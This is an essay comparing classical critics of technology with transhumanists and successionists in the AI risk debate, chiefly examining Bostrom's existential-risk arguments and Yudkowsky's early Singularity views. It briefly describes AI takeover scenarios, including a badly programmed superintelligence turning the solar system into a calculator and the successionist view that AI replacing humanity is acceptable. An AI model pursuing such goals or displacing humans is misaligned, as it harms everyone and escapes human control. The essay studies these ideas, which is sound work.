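# Transhumanists and successionists in the AI risk debate, compared with the classical critics of technology

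## What Heidegger, Ellul and Mumford feared, and what they were accused of

The philosophy of technology is the study of what tools, machines and technical methods are and what they do to the people who live with them. Its best-known authors in the mid-twentieth century were critics. Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), a German philosopher, Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French sociologist and theologian, and Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American historian, all came to think that modern technology threatens human life or freedom as a whole, however useful any one invention may be. Günther Anders, Hannah Arendt and Hans Jonas wrote in a similar spirit, and these six are the classical technology critics. Their opponents accused them of longing for the past and of clinging to a fixed idea of what a human being is.

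The debate about artificial intelligence has renewed attention to these older writers. Zimmerman (2026), an investor and co-founder of an AI company, traces present fears of runaway AI back through Heidegger and Ellul to Icarus and the Golem. But many of the people who founded the study of AI risk fit oddly into that lineage, because they want radical technology and posthuman futures. Some people in AI would even accept machines as humanity's heirs. Whether the old accusations apply to any of these people depends on what the older critics claimed and which of those claims the accusations fit.

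### Stock, technique and the megamachine

Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, starts from the ordinary view that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. He calls this view correct but thinks it misses what matters. For him, modern technology is above all a way in which things appear to people, and his main example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years without changing what the river was. In a hydroelectric plant, the current supplies pressure that turns turbines, the turbines drive other machines, and a network distributes the electricity. The plant makes the Rhine a supplier of water power. Heidegger calls such things "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept on call for further use. He anticipates the objection that the Rhine is still there in the landscape, and replies that it is there as something the holiday industry keeps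 available for tour groups.

Enframing (*Gestell* in German) is his name for the demand that drives people to see everything in this way. It is not a machine, and nobody invented it. People fall under it too. A forester who walks the same path as his grandfather now serves a demand for cellulose, whether he knows it or not. The cellulose is needed for paper, and the paper for newspapers and magazines. Heidegger fears that people will end up seeing themselves as stock while imagining themselves lords of the earth, and that enframing will drive out every other way of encountering things. He denies that the danger comes primarily from lethal machines. On his account, trying harder to control technology is no remedy, because the wish for control assumes that technology is a mere tool, a view he thinks inadequate.

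Ellul's key word is "technique", which covers much more than machines. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he rejects other writers' definitions as too narrow. The economist Jean Fourastié had defined technical progress as growth in the output from a fixed quantity of labour or raw material. Ellul objects that surgery, psychology and the hydrogen bomb are among the century's most developed techniques and have nothing to do with output. His own definition, which the philosopher Nolen Gertz quotes in a 2023 Commonweal article, is "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of activity.

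Gertz's example is a student who has ChatGPT write an essay. The essay is a means to a degree, the degree to a job and the job to money, so if efficiency is the only measure left, writing it oneself is a waste of time. Ellul also claimed that technique grows by a logic of its own, which makes the argument more than a complaint about lazy students. New methods build on earlier ones, and each has to fit the technical system before it fits any human need. A politician who tried to stop a line of development would put the security of the state at risk, and would depend on technicians to understand it. Ellul thought that nobody controlled this process, not even the technicians, and he remarked that very few of them want political power.

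In *The First Megamachine*, Mumford traced the origin of all this much further back, to the building of the pyramids. The Great Pyramid is 755 feet square at the base, and its sides differ in length by less than eight inches, yet its builders had no wheel, pulley or screw. Mumford concluded that they still had a machine, made "solely of human parts", and he meant this literally. The engineer Franz Reuleaux had defined a machine, roughly, as a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialised function, that operates under human control to transmit motion and perform work. An army of a hundred thousand labourers, trained to follow orders exactly and add nothing of their own, meets that definition, and Mumford put its power at about 10,000 horsepower.

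The megamachine is this organisation of people as parts. Priests supplied the knowledge that it ran on, and a bureaucracy passed the king's commands down without altering them. Its weakness lay in its components, who could refuse to work, and when royal authority failed the whole thing fell apart. Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, held that automation had at last removed this weakness. The system no longer had to rely on human parts that might harbour purposes different from its own. (Whether machines might come to have unwelcome purposes themselves is what much of the present argument about AI is about.)

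### The nostalgia charge

The accusation of nostalgia conflates two claims that need different answers. The first is that the critic is motivated by a dislike of new things and came up with the arguments afterwards. The second is that the critic judges the present by the standard of a lost past and counts every difference as a fault.

Zimmerman's essay is a recent example of the claim about motive. Greek, Jewish, Finnish and Hindu legends all tell of inventions that turn out badly, and Zimmerman infers that Heidegger and Ellul gave a modern form to "primal emotions" that people have always had. This may well explain why readers find the two persuasive, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. An old fear can be sound, and Zimmerman grants that these fears are "not entirely baseless". The motive also fits Mumford poorly. Lybeck, in *The critical theory of Lewis Mumford*, notes that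 Mumford is often credited with founding the history of technology as a discipline with *Technics and Civilization* in 1934. He was not neutral about technology, but simple dislike of machines is unlikely to explain why he spent decades studying them.

The claim about the standard is more serious. Don Ihde, Andrew Feenberg and Peter-Paul Verbeek, philosophers of technology of a later generation, accused the classical critics of romanticism and essentialism, and the romanticism is easy to find. Heidegger's good examples are a wooden bridge, a windmill, a peasant's field and a silver chalice made for a Greek rite. His bad ones are a power station, a coal district and mechanised farming. He distinguishes them on the principle that the windmill turns when the wind blows and does not unlock energy in order to store it. But that principle would put a medieval mill pond among the bad examples, because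 it holds water behind a dam until the miller wants it, which suggests that Heidegger chose the examples before the principle. Mumford praises the textiles of Damascus and the pottery of fifth-century Athens, and asks whether a lifetime among modern conveniences is worth the loss of a few years at Walden Pond. Ellul complains that technique has renounced all tradition. The hardest of these views to defend is one that Zimmerman quotes from Ellul, that whether man cures disease with antibiotics is "a matter of no real importance" compared with the search for truth and freedom.

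The critics were also accused of essentialism, which means treating modern technology as having a single essence, so that a dam and a hearing aid are fundamentally the same sort of thing. Another charge was determinism. According to Gertz, Feenberg faulted Ellul for neglecting the human decisions that drive technical progress. Gertz answers that Ellul was a pessimist precisely because he knew that people were making those decisions. This reading seems fair, but it gives the people making the decisions little guidance. Ellul named three ways out of the world that technique has made, which were a nuclear war, an act of God, and people recognizing what they have built, and he did not explain how to bring about the third. Someone could make either mistake without being attached to the past, so neither charge settles whether the critics were nostalgic.

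All three men have a defence against the charge of nostalgia in the strict sense. Heidegger writes that there is "no demonry of technology", and he puts those who curse it as the devil's work on the same level as those who push on with it blindly. He also says that going back to the Greeks is not "the absurd wish to revive what is past", though that line is limited evidence because the passage is about how to read early thinkers. His gloss on the verb "to save" is better evidence. People usually take the verb to mean securing a threatened thing as it was before, but he says it also means bringing the thing into its essence for the first time. Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, goes further and reads this whole way of thinking as directed at the future. In 1951 Heidegger told his students that "we are still not thinking", and Thomson takes the German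 to describe a kind of thinking that is always still arriving, rather than one that people once had and lost.

Mumford's defence is plainer. He would not deny "the many admirable products" of modern technology, and he asks for science and technics to be rebuilt so that people can intervene at every stage. His examples are mostly reforms for his own time, such as cities redesigned for walkers and hospitals that give the initiative in childbirth back to the mother. Nor does he claim that things were fine until the steam engine, since he dates the worst features of modern technology to the reign of the pharaohs. He is fond of the neolithic village, but his reason is that farmers and craftsmen there directed their own work, and he can want the same for an office in 1964.

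Ellul is harder to classify. On Gertz's reading, he wanted people to create a new reality concerned with what it means to be human, and had no plan to restore an old one. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) also criticized writers who frighten the public with monstrous future societies. He thought such visions were horrible but also "perfectly reassuring", because an author can attack an imaginary world without any risk. This suggests that he did not merely hate the new, since someone who did would have found those visions useful.

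So the claim about motive is poorly supported, but the claim about the standard is right in some cases. Mumford's work suggests how to tell which ones. A comparison with the past does no harm if the critic can say what was valuable in the old thing without mentioning that it was old. Mumford usually can, but Heidegger has more trouble. He says enframing conceals what is primarily a Greek understanding of making, and most readers would have to accept a great deal of his philosophy to see why losing that understanding matters.

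### The humanism charge

The other accusation is "humanism", which is ordinarily a term of praise. Here it can mean that a critic assumes a fixed human essence, separate from tools, which technology then invades from outside. It can also mean that a critic counts only human interests when judging whether a change is good or bad.

Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), a French philosopher, argued the first part in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958). He thought that educated people had lost touch with machines, and while teaching at a lycée in Tours he had set up a basement laboratory where pupils could experiment with the devices he discussed in class. Sunseri (2024), in *Technological Humanism in Gilbert Simondon*, quotes his complaint that the supposed opposition between man and machine is false and hides "behind a facile humanism a reality rich in human effort and natural forces".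 Technical objects mediate between people and nature, so anyone who defends humanity against them is defending it against some of its own work. Simondon blamed the mistake on a habit of seeing the machine as a closed block that repeats the same motions for ever. *Introduction to Simondon* repeats his harshest criticism, that contemporary culture had become a "system of defence against technics".

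In these passages Simondon blames a culture and names no author, so whether his criticism applies to Heidegger, Ellul or Mumford needs checking. He did not want to abolish humanism. According to Sunseri, he hoped for a new kind that would free people from whatever alienates them without assuming that human nature differs fundamentally from that of all other beings.

The second part of the charge, about whose interests count, belongs to a wider criticism of humanism, which Farman (2022) sets out in the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*. Humanists described people as the one exception in nature, with reason and the freedom to make their own laws, and did not extend the same political and legal rights to beings without those attributes. Critics blame this exceptionalism for the over-exploitation of nature. They add that the supposedly universal human being long excluded women and colonised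 peoples.

Heidegger has the strongest reply. He wrote against humanism in 1947, and his essay on technology attacks the modern belief that everything man meets is his own construct. He argues that people respond to how things show themselves rather than deciding it. He is troubled by what happens to the river and the soil as well as to the people beside them, so he does not obviously count only human interests. But he still thinks humans have an essence. The real threat, he says, "has already affected man in his essence", by which he means man's "needed belonging to revealing", his part in how things come to show themselves. This essence is a relation rather than a list of traits such as reason or upright posture, so it is much less rigid than the human nature Simondon objected to, although in the essay only human beings have it.

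Mumford is more open to this criticism. He wants a return to "the human center", and he tells his readers to ask what is good for man before they ask what is good for science or technology. Mumford (1966), in *The Myth of the Machine*, describes man as a creature whose true life lies in the symbolic activities, such as poetry, music, myth and science, that give work its significance. He adds that Marx was wrong to give the instruments of production the directing role in human development. This account of human nature treats tools as secondary, much as Simondon complained. But Mumford also sees people as still developing. He values autonomy as a condition of their further development, and he dreads that this development will stop. He also lists ecological complexity among the things worth favouring, which is more than a narrow concern for human interests would require.

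Ellul wrote that the computer sets absolute rationality against what has "hitherto constituted" the human person, a sentence that either side could use. By writing "hitherto", he concedes that the person has a history and might have been otherwise. Gertz is less careful when he applies Ellul to AI. He asks whether people can bring their "human values" into line with their humanity, which makes sense only if humanity is something separate from the values people actually hold.

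### Transhumanists and successionists

Mumford feared that the system's ultimate aim was to "transfer the attributes of life to the machine". Some people hope for something similar.

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits on lifespan, intellect and body. Farman credits the word to Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first president of the British Humanist Association. Huxley used it in 1957 for the hope that the human species might transcend itself as a whole. The movement took shape in California in the 1980s, among people interested in space travel, computing and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). In 1998 the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. A posthuman is a being, whether descended from humans or built, whose capacities far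 exceed those of any present human.

Farman finds two conflicting tendencies in transhumanism. Some transhumanists claim the Enlightenment as their heritage and point out that people have always developed along with their tools. Simondon had made a similar point against facile humanism. Others expect a radical break, after which machine intelligence takes over and humans are obsolete. Farman calls both groups transhumanist, but a separate word for people who approve of the second outcome is clearer. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take over the future from humanity. Predicting this outcome does not make someone a successionist, since they may be appalled by it.

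Two possible versions of the year 2300 show how transhumanism differs from successionism. In the first, the descendants of people now alive live for centuries and think far faster than anyone does today, thanks to implants and gene therapies they chose for themselves. In the second, the last human has died, and artificial minds that a company built run the planet, prove beautiful theorems and enjoy their lives. Both worlds contain posthumans. A transhumanist welcomes the first, but transhumanism doesn't commit anyone to accepting the second, where no humans are left to be free. A successionist finds the second acceptable and may be glad of it. The same person can hold both views, but a successionist may have no interest in implants.

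Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that their makers or users intend. Anyone who hopes for the first of those worlds has reason to want it, because powerful AI with other goals could bring about the second, or a worse one in which the machines enjoy nothing. The classical critics give reasons to distrust the project. Heidegger had already described the wish to get technology "spiritually in hand", and thought that it grows more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control. Gertz, following Ellul, objects that current human values produced AI, so aligning machines with them would not solve the original problem. Most people who work on AI risk start instead from the thought that the technology could be wonderful and that its makers may fail to control it.

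Critics accused Heidegger, Ellul and Mumford of nostalgia and humanism. Does enthusiasm for technology protect arguments about AI risk from the same charges, and what new weaknesses does it introduce?

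## Nick Bostrom: extinction as the loss of a posthuman future

In 2002 Nick Bostrom, the Swedish-born co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, published the definition of existential risk that most later writers have used or adapted. He promotes radical technology, and his hopes for it led him to catalogue the ways it could kill everyone. He thinks extinction would be a catastrophe largely because of what humanity could otherwise become, and he hopes it will become posthuman.

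He worked on this idea at Oxford for almost two decades. According to *Media resources and contact information*, a page on one of his websites, he directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024 and now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded.

### From boundless expansion to catastrophe

Transhumanists placed much of their hope in cryonics, nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) and artificial superintelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, traces all three technologies through mostly American sources from the 1960s onward and finds three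 pictures of how posthumans might come about. In the "Promethean" picture, individuals with unlimited freedom remake themselves. In the "spontaneous" picture, posthumans emerge through the market, which organises knowledge that no planner could gather. The "scalar" picture depends on adding up individual interests over a very long time and acting rationally on the total. Taillandier treats all three pictures as attempts to think about unprecedented change in the terms of postwar liberalism.

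Another essay by Taillandier, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, covers transhumanist visions ranging from utopia to catastrophe. Some transhumanists imagined a revolutionary break, and others a gradual improvement through the ethical use of enhancement. A third group wanted above all to reduce existential risk, so that intelligence and civilisation would survive in the long term. Taillandier sorts such visions into libertarian, liberal and conservative ones. People who worry about existential risk are conservative in the sense that they want to conserve something, though most of what Bostrom wants to conserve does not exist yet.

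Transhumanists' hopes for nanotechnology also gave them reason to fear it, because a device that could repair an ageing body molecule by molecule would be closely related to one that could consume the biosphere. The sources of Bostrom's 2002 paper reflect this connection. He relied on Eric Drexler and Robert Freitas for the dangers of nanotechnology, and both were also among its main promoters. He presented an early version of the paper to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and cited a *Transhumanist FAQ*, which he had co-written, for the meaning of "posthuman".

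### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom counts a harm as terminal if it kills its victims or permanently cripples them in a way that radically reduces their potential to live as they wish, and he gives a life sentence in prison as an example. His definition of existential risk therefore covers any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

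He then names four kinds of existential disaster, alluding to T. S. Eliot. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never reach posthumanity, by which Bostrom means a society of technologically enhanced beings that we might one day become. In a shriek, some posthumans arrive but realise only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. This could happen if one uploaded mind (a person's mind transferred to a computer) quickly overtook everyone else and arranged the world to suit itself. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things people value. Only the bang makes sense without the idea of posthumanity.

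Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of extinction. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%.

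The calculating machine fits Bostrom's definition awkwardly because it is intelligent and comes from Earth, so unless one denies that it is alive, Earth-originating intelligent life has not gone extinct. He partly deals with this by also listing flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, where the problem is the machine's poor goals. The wording matters for successionism because, under a literal reading, it would not be an existential catastrophe if artificial minds replaced humanity and went on to do everything worth doing. Bostrom's description of posthumans as beings that *we* might become suggests the opposite, and the 2002 paper does not settle the matter. The paper does show that the charge of humanism, in the sense of counting only human interests, fits him badly.

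The whimper is the strangest of the four because nothing in it malfunctions. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so evolution would speed up enormously. Some of these beings would spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, worthwhile activities that do not help them compete, while others would spend everything on growth. Unless someone enforced property rights almost perfectly across cosmic distances, the hobbyists would die out, and the winners might not even be conscious. Ellul similarly feared that technique would let efficiency drive out every other aim. Bostrom's remedy, which Ellul would have hated, is a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, that could tax the non-hobbyists.

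### Why "Astronomical Waste" puts safety before speed

If an existential disaster is bad because of lost potential, how bad it is depends on how much potential there is. Bostrom (2003) estimates this in *Astronomical Waste*. He argues that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, so each year in which nobody settles space reduces the number of such lives there could be.

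The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom takes an estimate that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could run about 10²⁵ simulated human minds at a time, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸. If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he repeats the calculation with biological humans. Ten billion people around each star would make 10²³ people, so each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

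Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, though he acknowledges that these numbers seem to favor speed, since settling space even one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could. Never settling space would be a far larger loss than settling it late, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

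He doesn't show the calculation behind this result, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that settled space would support good lives at a steady rate for T years, and that humanity's chance of reaching that stage is p. The expected value of the future is then proportional to p × T. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × T years' worth of value, while a delay of d years loses at most d years' worth, even if success is otherwise certain. The safer course is therefore better whenever d is less than 0.01 × T. Even if T is only a billion years, that threshold is 10 million years.

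The number of lives per second does not affect this comparison. The figure of 10²⁹ may be far too high, but the case for safety over speed would be just as strong if each star could support only a village. The case depends on the good era lasting vastly longer than the delay, and on future lives adding to the total value of the world even though the people living them would otherwise never exist. If both assumptions hold, very small reductions in risk justify substantial delays. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of existential disaster by one part in a hundred million.

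Bostrom says that you don't have to be a utilitarian to accept this. Someone who cares about relationships, noble character or beauty can reach the same conclusion, as long as they don't count a person's welfare for less because many other happy people exist, and don't discount the future too steeply. But the argument has less broad appeal than this suggests. Many people believe it is good to make people happy but have no view, or a negative one, on whether it is good to make more happy people, and for them an empty supercluster deprives nobody.

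Putting safety before speed is compatible with developing AI quickly. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening the ones that protect against them. He included superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, reasoning that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later and that it could help with other risks, especially nanotechnology. His paper on the ethics of AI adds the condition that the designers must first work out how to give the machine human-friendly motivations. "Astronomical Waste" implies that the time lost to a pause in AI research would hardly matter if the pause made the world safer, but someone who accepts the paper's argument still has to estimate whether it would.

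### A standard taken from a possible future

Critics of technology are charged with nostalgia when they seem to dislike new things and to measure the present against a lost past. Neither part of the charge fits Bostrom, who clearly doesn't dislike new things and measures the present against a future that may never come.

One of Bostrom's "crunches" begins when a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make its rule permanent. If the movement stops technological progress for good, he counts that as an existential disaster, even if everyone lives comfortably. His example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. If the whole world settled permanently for Mumford's neolithic villages or Heidegger's wooden bridges, Bostrom would have to class that as an existential disaster too, though of a different kind from nuclear annihilation.

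Bostrom denies that technology is to blame for existential risk. He says the greatest dangers come from technology, but that without it our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". He acknowledges that this conclusion follows from his definition. If failing to become posthuman counts as a disaster, nobody can avoid disaster without advanced technology. Someone who thinks a peaceful farming society lasting a million years would be a fine outcome will not be persuaded by the definition. They would need an argument that the posthuman alternative is so much better that missing it would be a catastrophe.

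Bostrom escapes the old charge but risks the opposite mistake, counting every shortfall from an imagined future as a loss. One can give him the test that Mumford usually passed, by asking him to say what is good about the posthuman future without mentioning that it is advanced. In "Astronomical Waste" he can, because the good things are happy lives and, on a richer view, friendship, character and beauty, which a Greek potter would have recognised. He does less well in the 2002 paper, where never becoming posthuman is a disaster however well people live. Mumford also had the advantage that archaeologists can check what he said about neolithic villages, whereas nobody can check whether the inhabitants of a settled supercluster would be happy.

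Bostrom's accounting on a cosmic scale may also bother readers of Heidegger, who objected to reducing a river to a supply of power. Hecker (2018) gives the concept of existential risk a Heideggerian reading in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*.

### The charge of techno-utopianism

The best-known objection to Bostrom's definition came from inside the field, from Carla Zoe Cremer, who was affiliated with Bostrom's own institute, and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase the harm. In the book version (2024), they call the dominant approach "techno-utopian" and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one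 with the most total well-being, however many people it takes to produce it. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long-run future.

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition builds in these beliefs. They ask the reader to imagine that humanity persists sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under the original definition, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same class as near-term extinction by nuclear war. They think most people would find it bizarre to equate the two.

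Bostrom can partly answer this objection, since putting two outcomes in one category doesn't imply that they are equally bad. He also thought crunches were much less likely than bangs and should not dominate anyone's thinking. But his rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule gives no reason to prefer the billion quiet years to the nuclear war, because both count as failures. So the objection is a fair criticism of the rule, though slightly too harsh on the definition.

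Cremer and Kemp also argue that the techno-utopian view is rare. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, and total utilitarians must be a small part of that group. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that none of this makes the view false, but they argue that when people disagree about values and facts, it is risky to let a small and influential group choose which dangers everyone else should face.

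The 2002 paper partly supports this worry. In it, Bostrom argued that if a state pressed ahead with a sufficiently dangerous technology and refused regulation, other states should treat the decision as an act of aggression and might have to attack first. His example is nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, which almost anyone would want to stop, and he does not suggest forcing anybody to become posthuman. Still, someone who accepts that pre-emptive force may be needed should define disaster in a way that the people attacked could accept.

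The best reply to Cremer and Kemp is that extinction is bad on nearly any ethical view, as they themselves agree. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. Others appeal to obligations between generations. A researcher can therefore give up transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism and still fear that AI will kill everyone.

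I̶t is a good reply, but it rescues only part of what Bostrom wanted.

It covers the bangs, but it doesn't support the idea that a crunch is a catastrophe, and it removes the overwhelming weight that "Astronomical Waste" put on survival. Bostrom recognized this in 2003. He wrote that if extinction is bad only for the people it kills, the harm is about 40 years of lost life for each of six billion people, which is comparable to the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but not the only thing that matters. The defender can limit existential risk to extinction, a concept nearly everyone can share, but then preventing it has to compete with other causes for money and attention. The broad concept easily justifies putting existential risk ahead of those causes, but only if one accepts the contested ethics.

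Cremer and Kemp would study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be. This seems right for estimating probabilities, since the chance that AI kills everyone does not depend on whether posthumans are worth having. It would also prevent people from confusing extinction with existential catastrophe, as journalists have repeatedly done when reporting the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. The separation helps less in setting priorities, because how much to spend on preventing something depends on how bad it is.

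### Whether people now alive change the answer

Bostrom noticed from the start that his argument leaves out the interests of people now alive, but he did not resolve the problem. Most of them would like to go on living, and some would like to become posthuman themselves. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, he observed that if a good future has to contain many of the people alive today, then the 150,000 deaths a day are part of an ongoing disaster. Even if humanity became posthuman smoothly eighty years later, it would be too late for nearly all of them.

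"Astronomical Waste" also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which people's obligations are mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway, and merely possible people have no claim to be created. Bostrom argued that if there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy the settled universe, the expected benefit to them could be astronomical. Somebody with this view should therefore care about the speed of technological development as well as its safety, and has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

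Bostrom's recent work has moved towards these people. *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would give life purpose in the future he has defended for decades, once technology had solved the practical problems. He discusses the book's purpose, material abundance, work and surveillance in *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. On 1 October 2026 the New York Times featured him on its opinion podcast, *Interesting Times*. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, cited the appearance as an example of journalists giving a platform to a movement they know too little about.

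Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. Critics of AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence might help medicine keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

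IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put the lifespan at 1,200 to 1,400 years and called the estimate theoretical. The estimate comes from assuming that ageing can be stopped and then doing a division, with no other biology involved. The 97% figure depends heavily on this estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at about a third.

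Few people would choose between launching at once and never launching, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research continues. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%) and m₁ the rate afterwards (0.07%). The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The launch time that maximises life expectancy is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

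and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 5%, the formula says to launch now. Starting from 20%, it says to wait about eight months, and from 50%, a little over nine years. In both of the cases with a wait, the launch comes when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%.

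That number comes from comparing the benefit of waiting with the harm, though many readers will find it absurd. At 19%, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. The ordinary deaths during that year would do people about as much harm as the lower risk would do them good, so there is nothing to gain by waiting longer.

Concern for people now alive therefore drastically changes the earlier conclusion. In 2003, a year's delay was worth accepting if it reduced the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Here the reduction must be about two percentage points, some twenty million times as large. The difference comes entirely from leaving possible future people out of the calculation, not from any facts about AI.

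Bostrom has not taken back the older argument. A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites "Astronomical Waste" for the point that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, which also counts possible future generations. In a preface to the forum version, he says he had planned to analyse that standpoint too but might never get round to it, and that other important factors bear on which timeline would be best overall. The paper does not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and its 97% figure should not be taken as his considered verdict on AI risk.

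Bostrom spends most of the paper testing whether more realistic assumptions overturn the result. Discounting future years favours a later launch in the basic model, but can favour an earlier one if life afterwards would be much better. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, which suggests that extra years matter less to them the more they have. When Bostrom adjusts for this using a standard figure from health economics, the acceptable risk in the simplest model falls only from 97% to about 93%. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving them priority favours an earlier launch.

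In a more detailed model, Bostrom lets the pace of safety research vary over time. He expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. Under the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", he recommends reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly, for months or a few years, before full deployment.

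This argument has two weaknesses. Bostrom admits that if other research were about to slow ageing dramatically, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years for safer AI, since most people would live to see it. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although much of the case for haste depends on it not happening. The surgery analogy has a deeper problem. Most patients care a good deal about the children, friends and country they would leave behind, but none of these would remain if superintelligence killed everyone. Bostrom discusses love for relatives, and suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's concern for their parents. He mentions in a note that people may also care about future generations, but his models do not include this concern. People now alive have it, so even a view that counts only them has some reason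 to include it.

The new paper also comes closer to fitting the humanism charge than anything in his early work. Bostrom sets aside several topics as "arcane", including digital minds with moral status. He thinks they matter, but his calculations count only existing people, who could gain lives far longer than any human has had.

Bostrom has feared what his first paper called a crunch since 2002, and a permanent ban on AI development would be one. His list of ways that a pause could go wrong includes a short moratorium hardening into a permanent ban. He thinks this is most likely under a tightly enforced international prohibition, because the work could not continue anywhere. He would prefer the leading company to use some of its head start for safety, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up. His 2003 and 2026 arguments differ on how long a pause must last to be as bad as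 a permanent ban. Under the 2003 argument, a thousand-year pause loses almost nothing provided that it ends and humanity survives it, whereas under the 2026 argument it is equivalent to a permanent ban for everyone now alive.

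## Eliezer Yudkowsky: from hastening superintelligence to opposing it

Unlike Bostrom, who attached conditions to superintelligence from the start, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, at first wanted it unconditionally. He is now the best-known opponent of building it. He was already a transhumanist at seventeen and remains one, so his case is a good test of whether someone can fear AI without disliking technology or the future.

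### The rush to the Singularity

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalls reading a library copy of *True Names*, by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge wrote there that history would reach "a kind of singularity" and the world would pass beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky recalls thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity".

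In *Sites*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) recommended the essay to "all humans on the planet Earth". He described the essay as an attempt to show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after they arrived. He also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. These ideas are hard to reconcile, because if nobody can say anything about the world after superintelligence, that includes whether it is worth hurrying towards.

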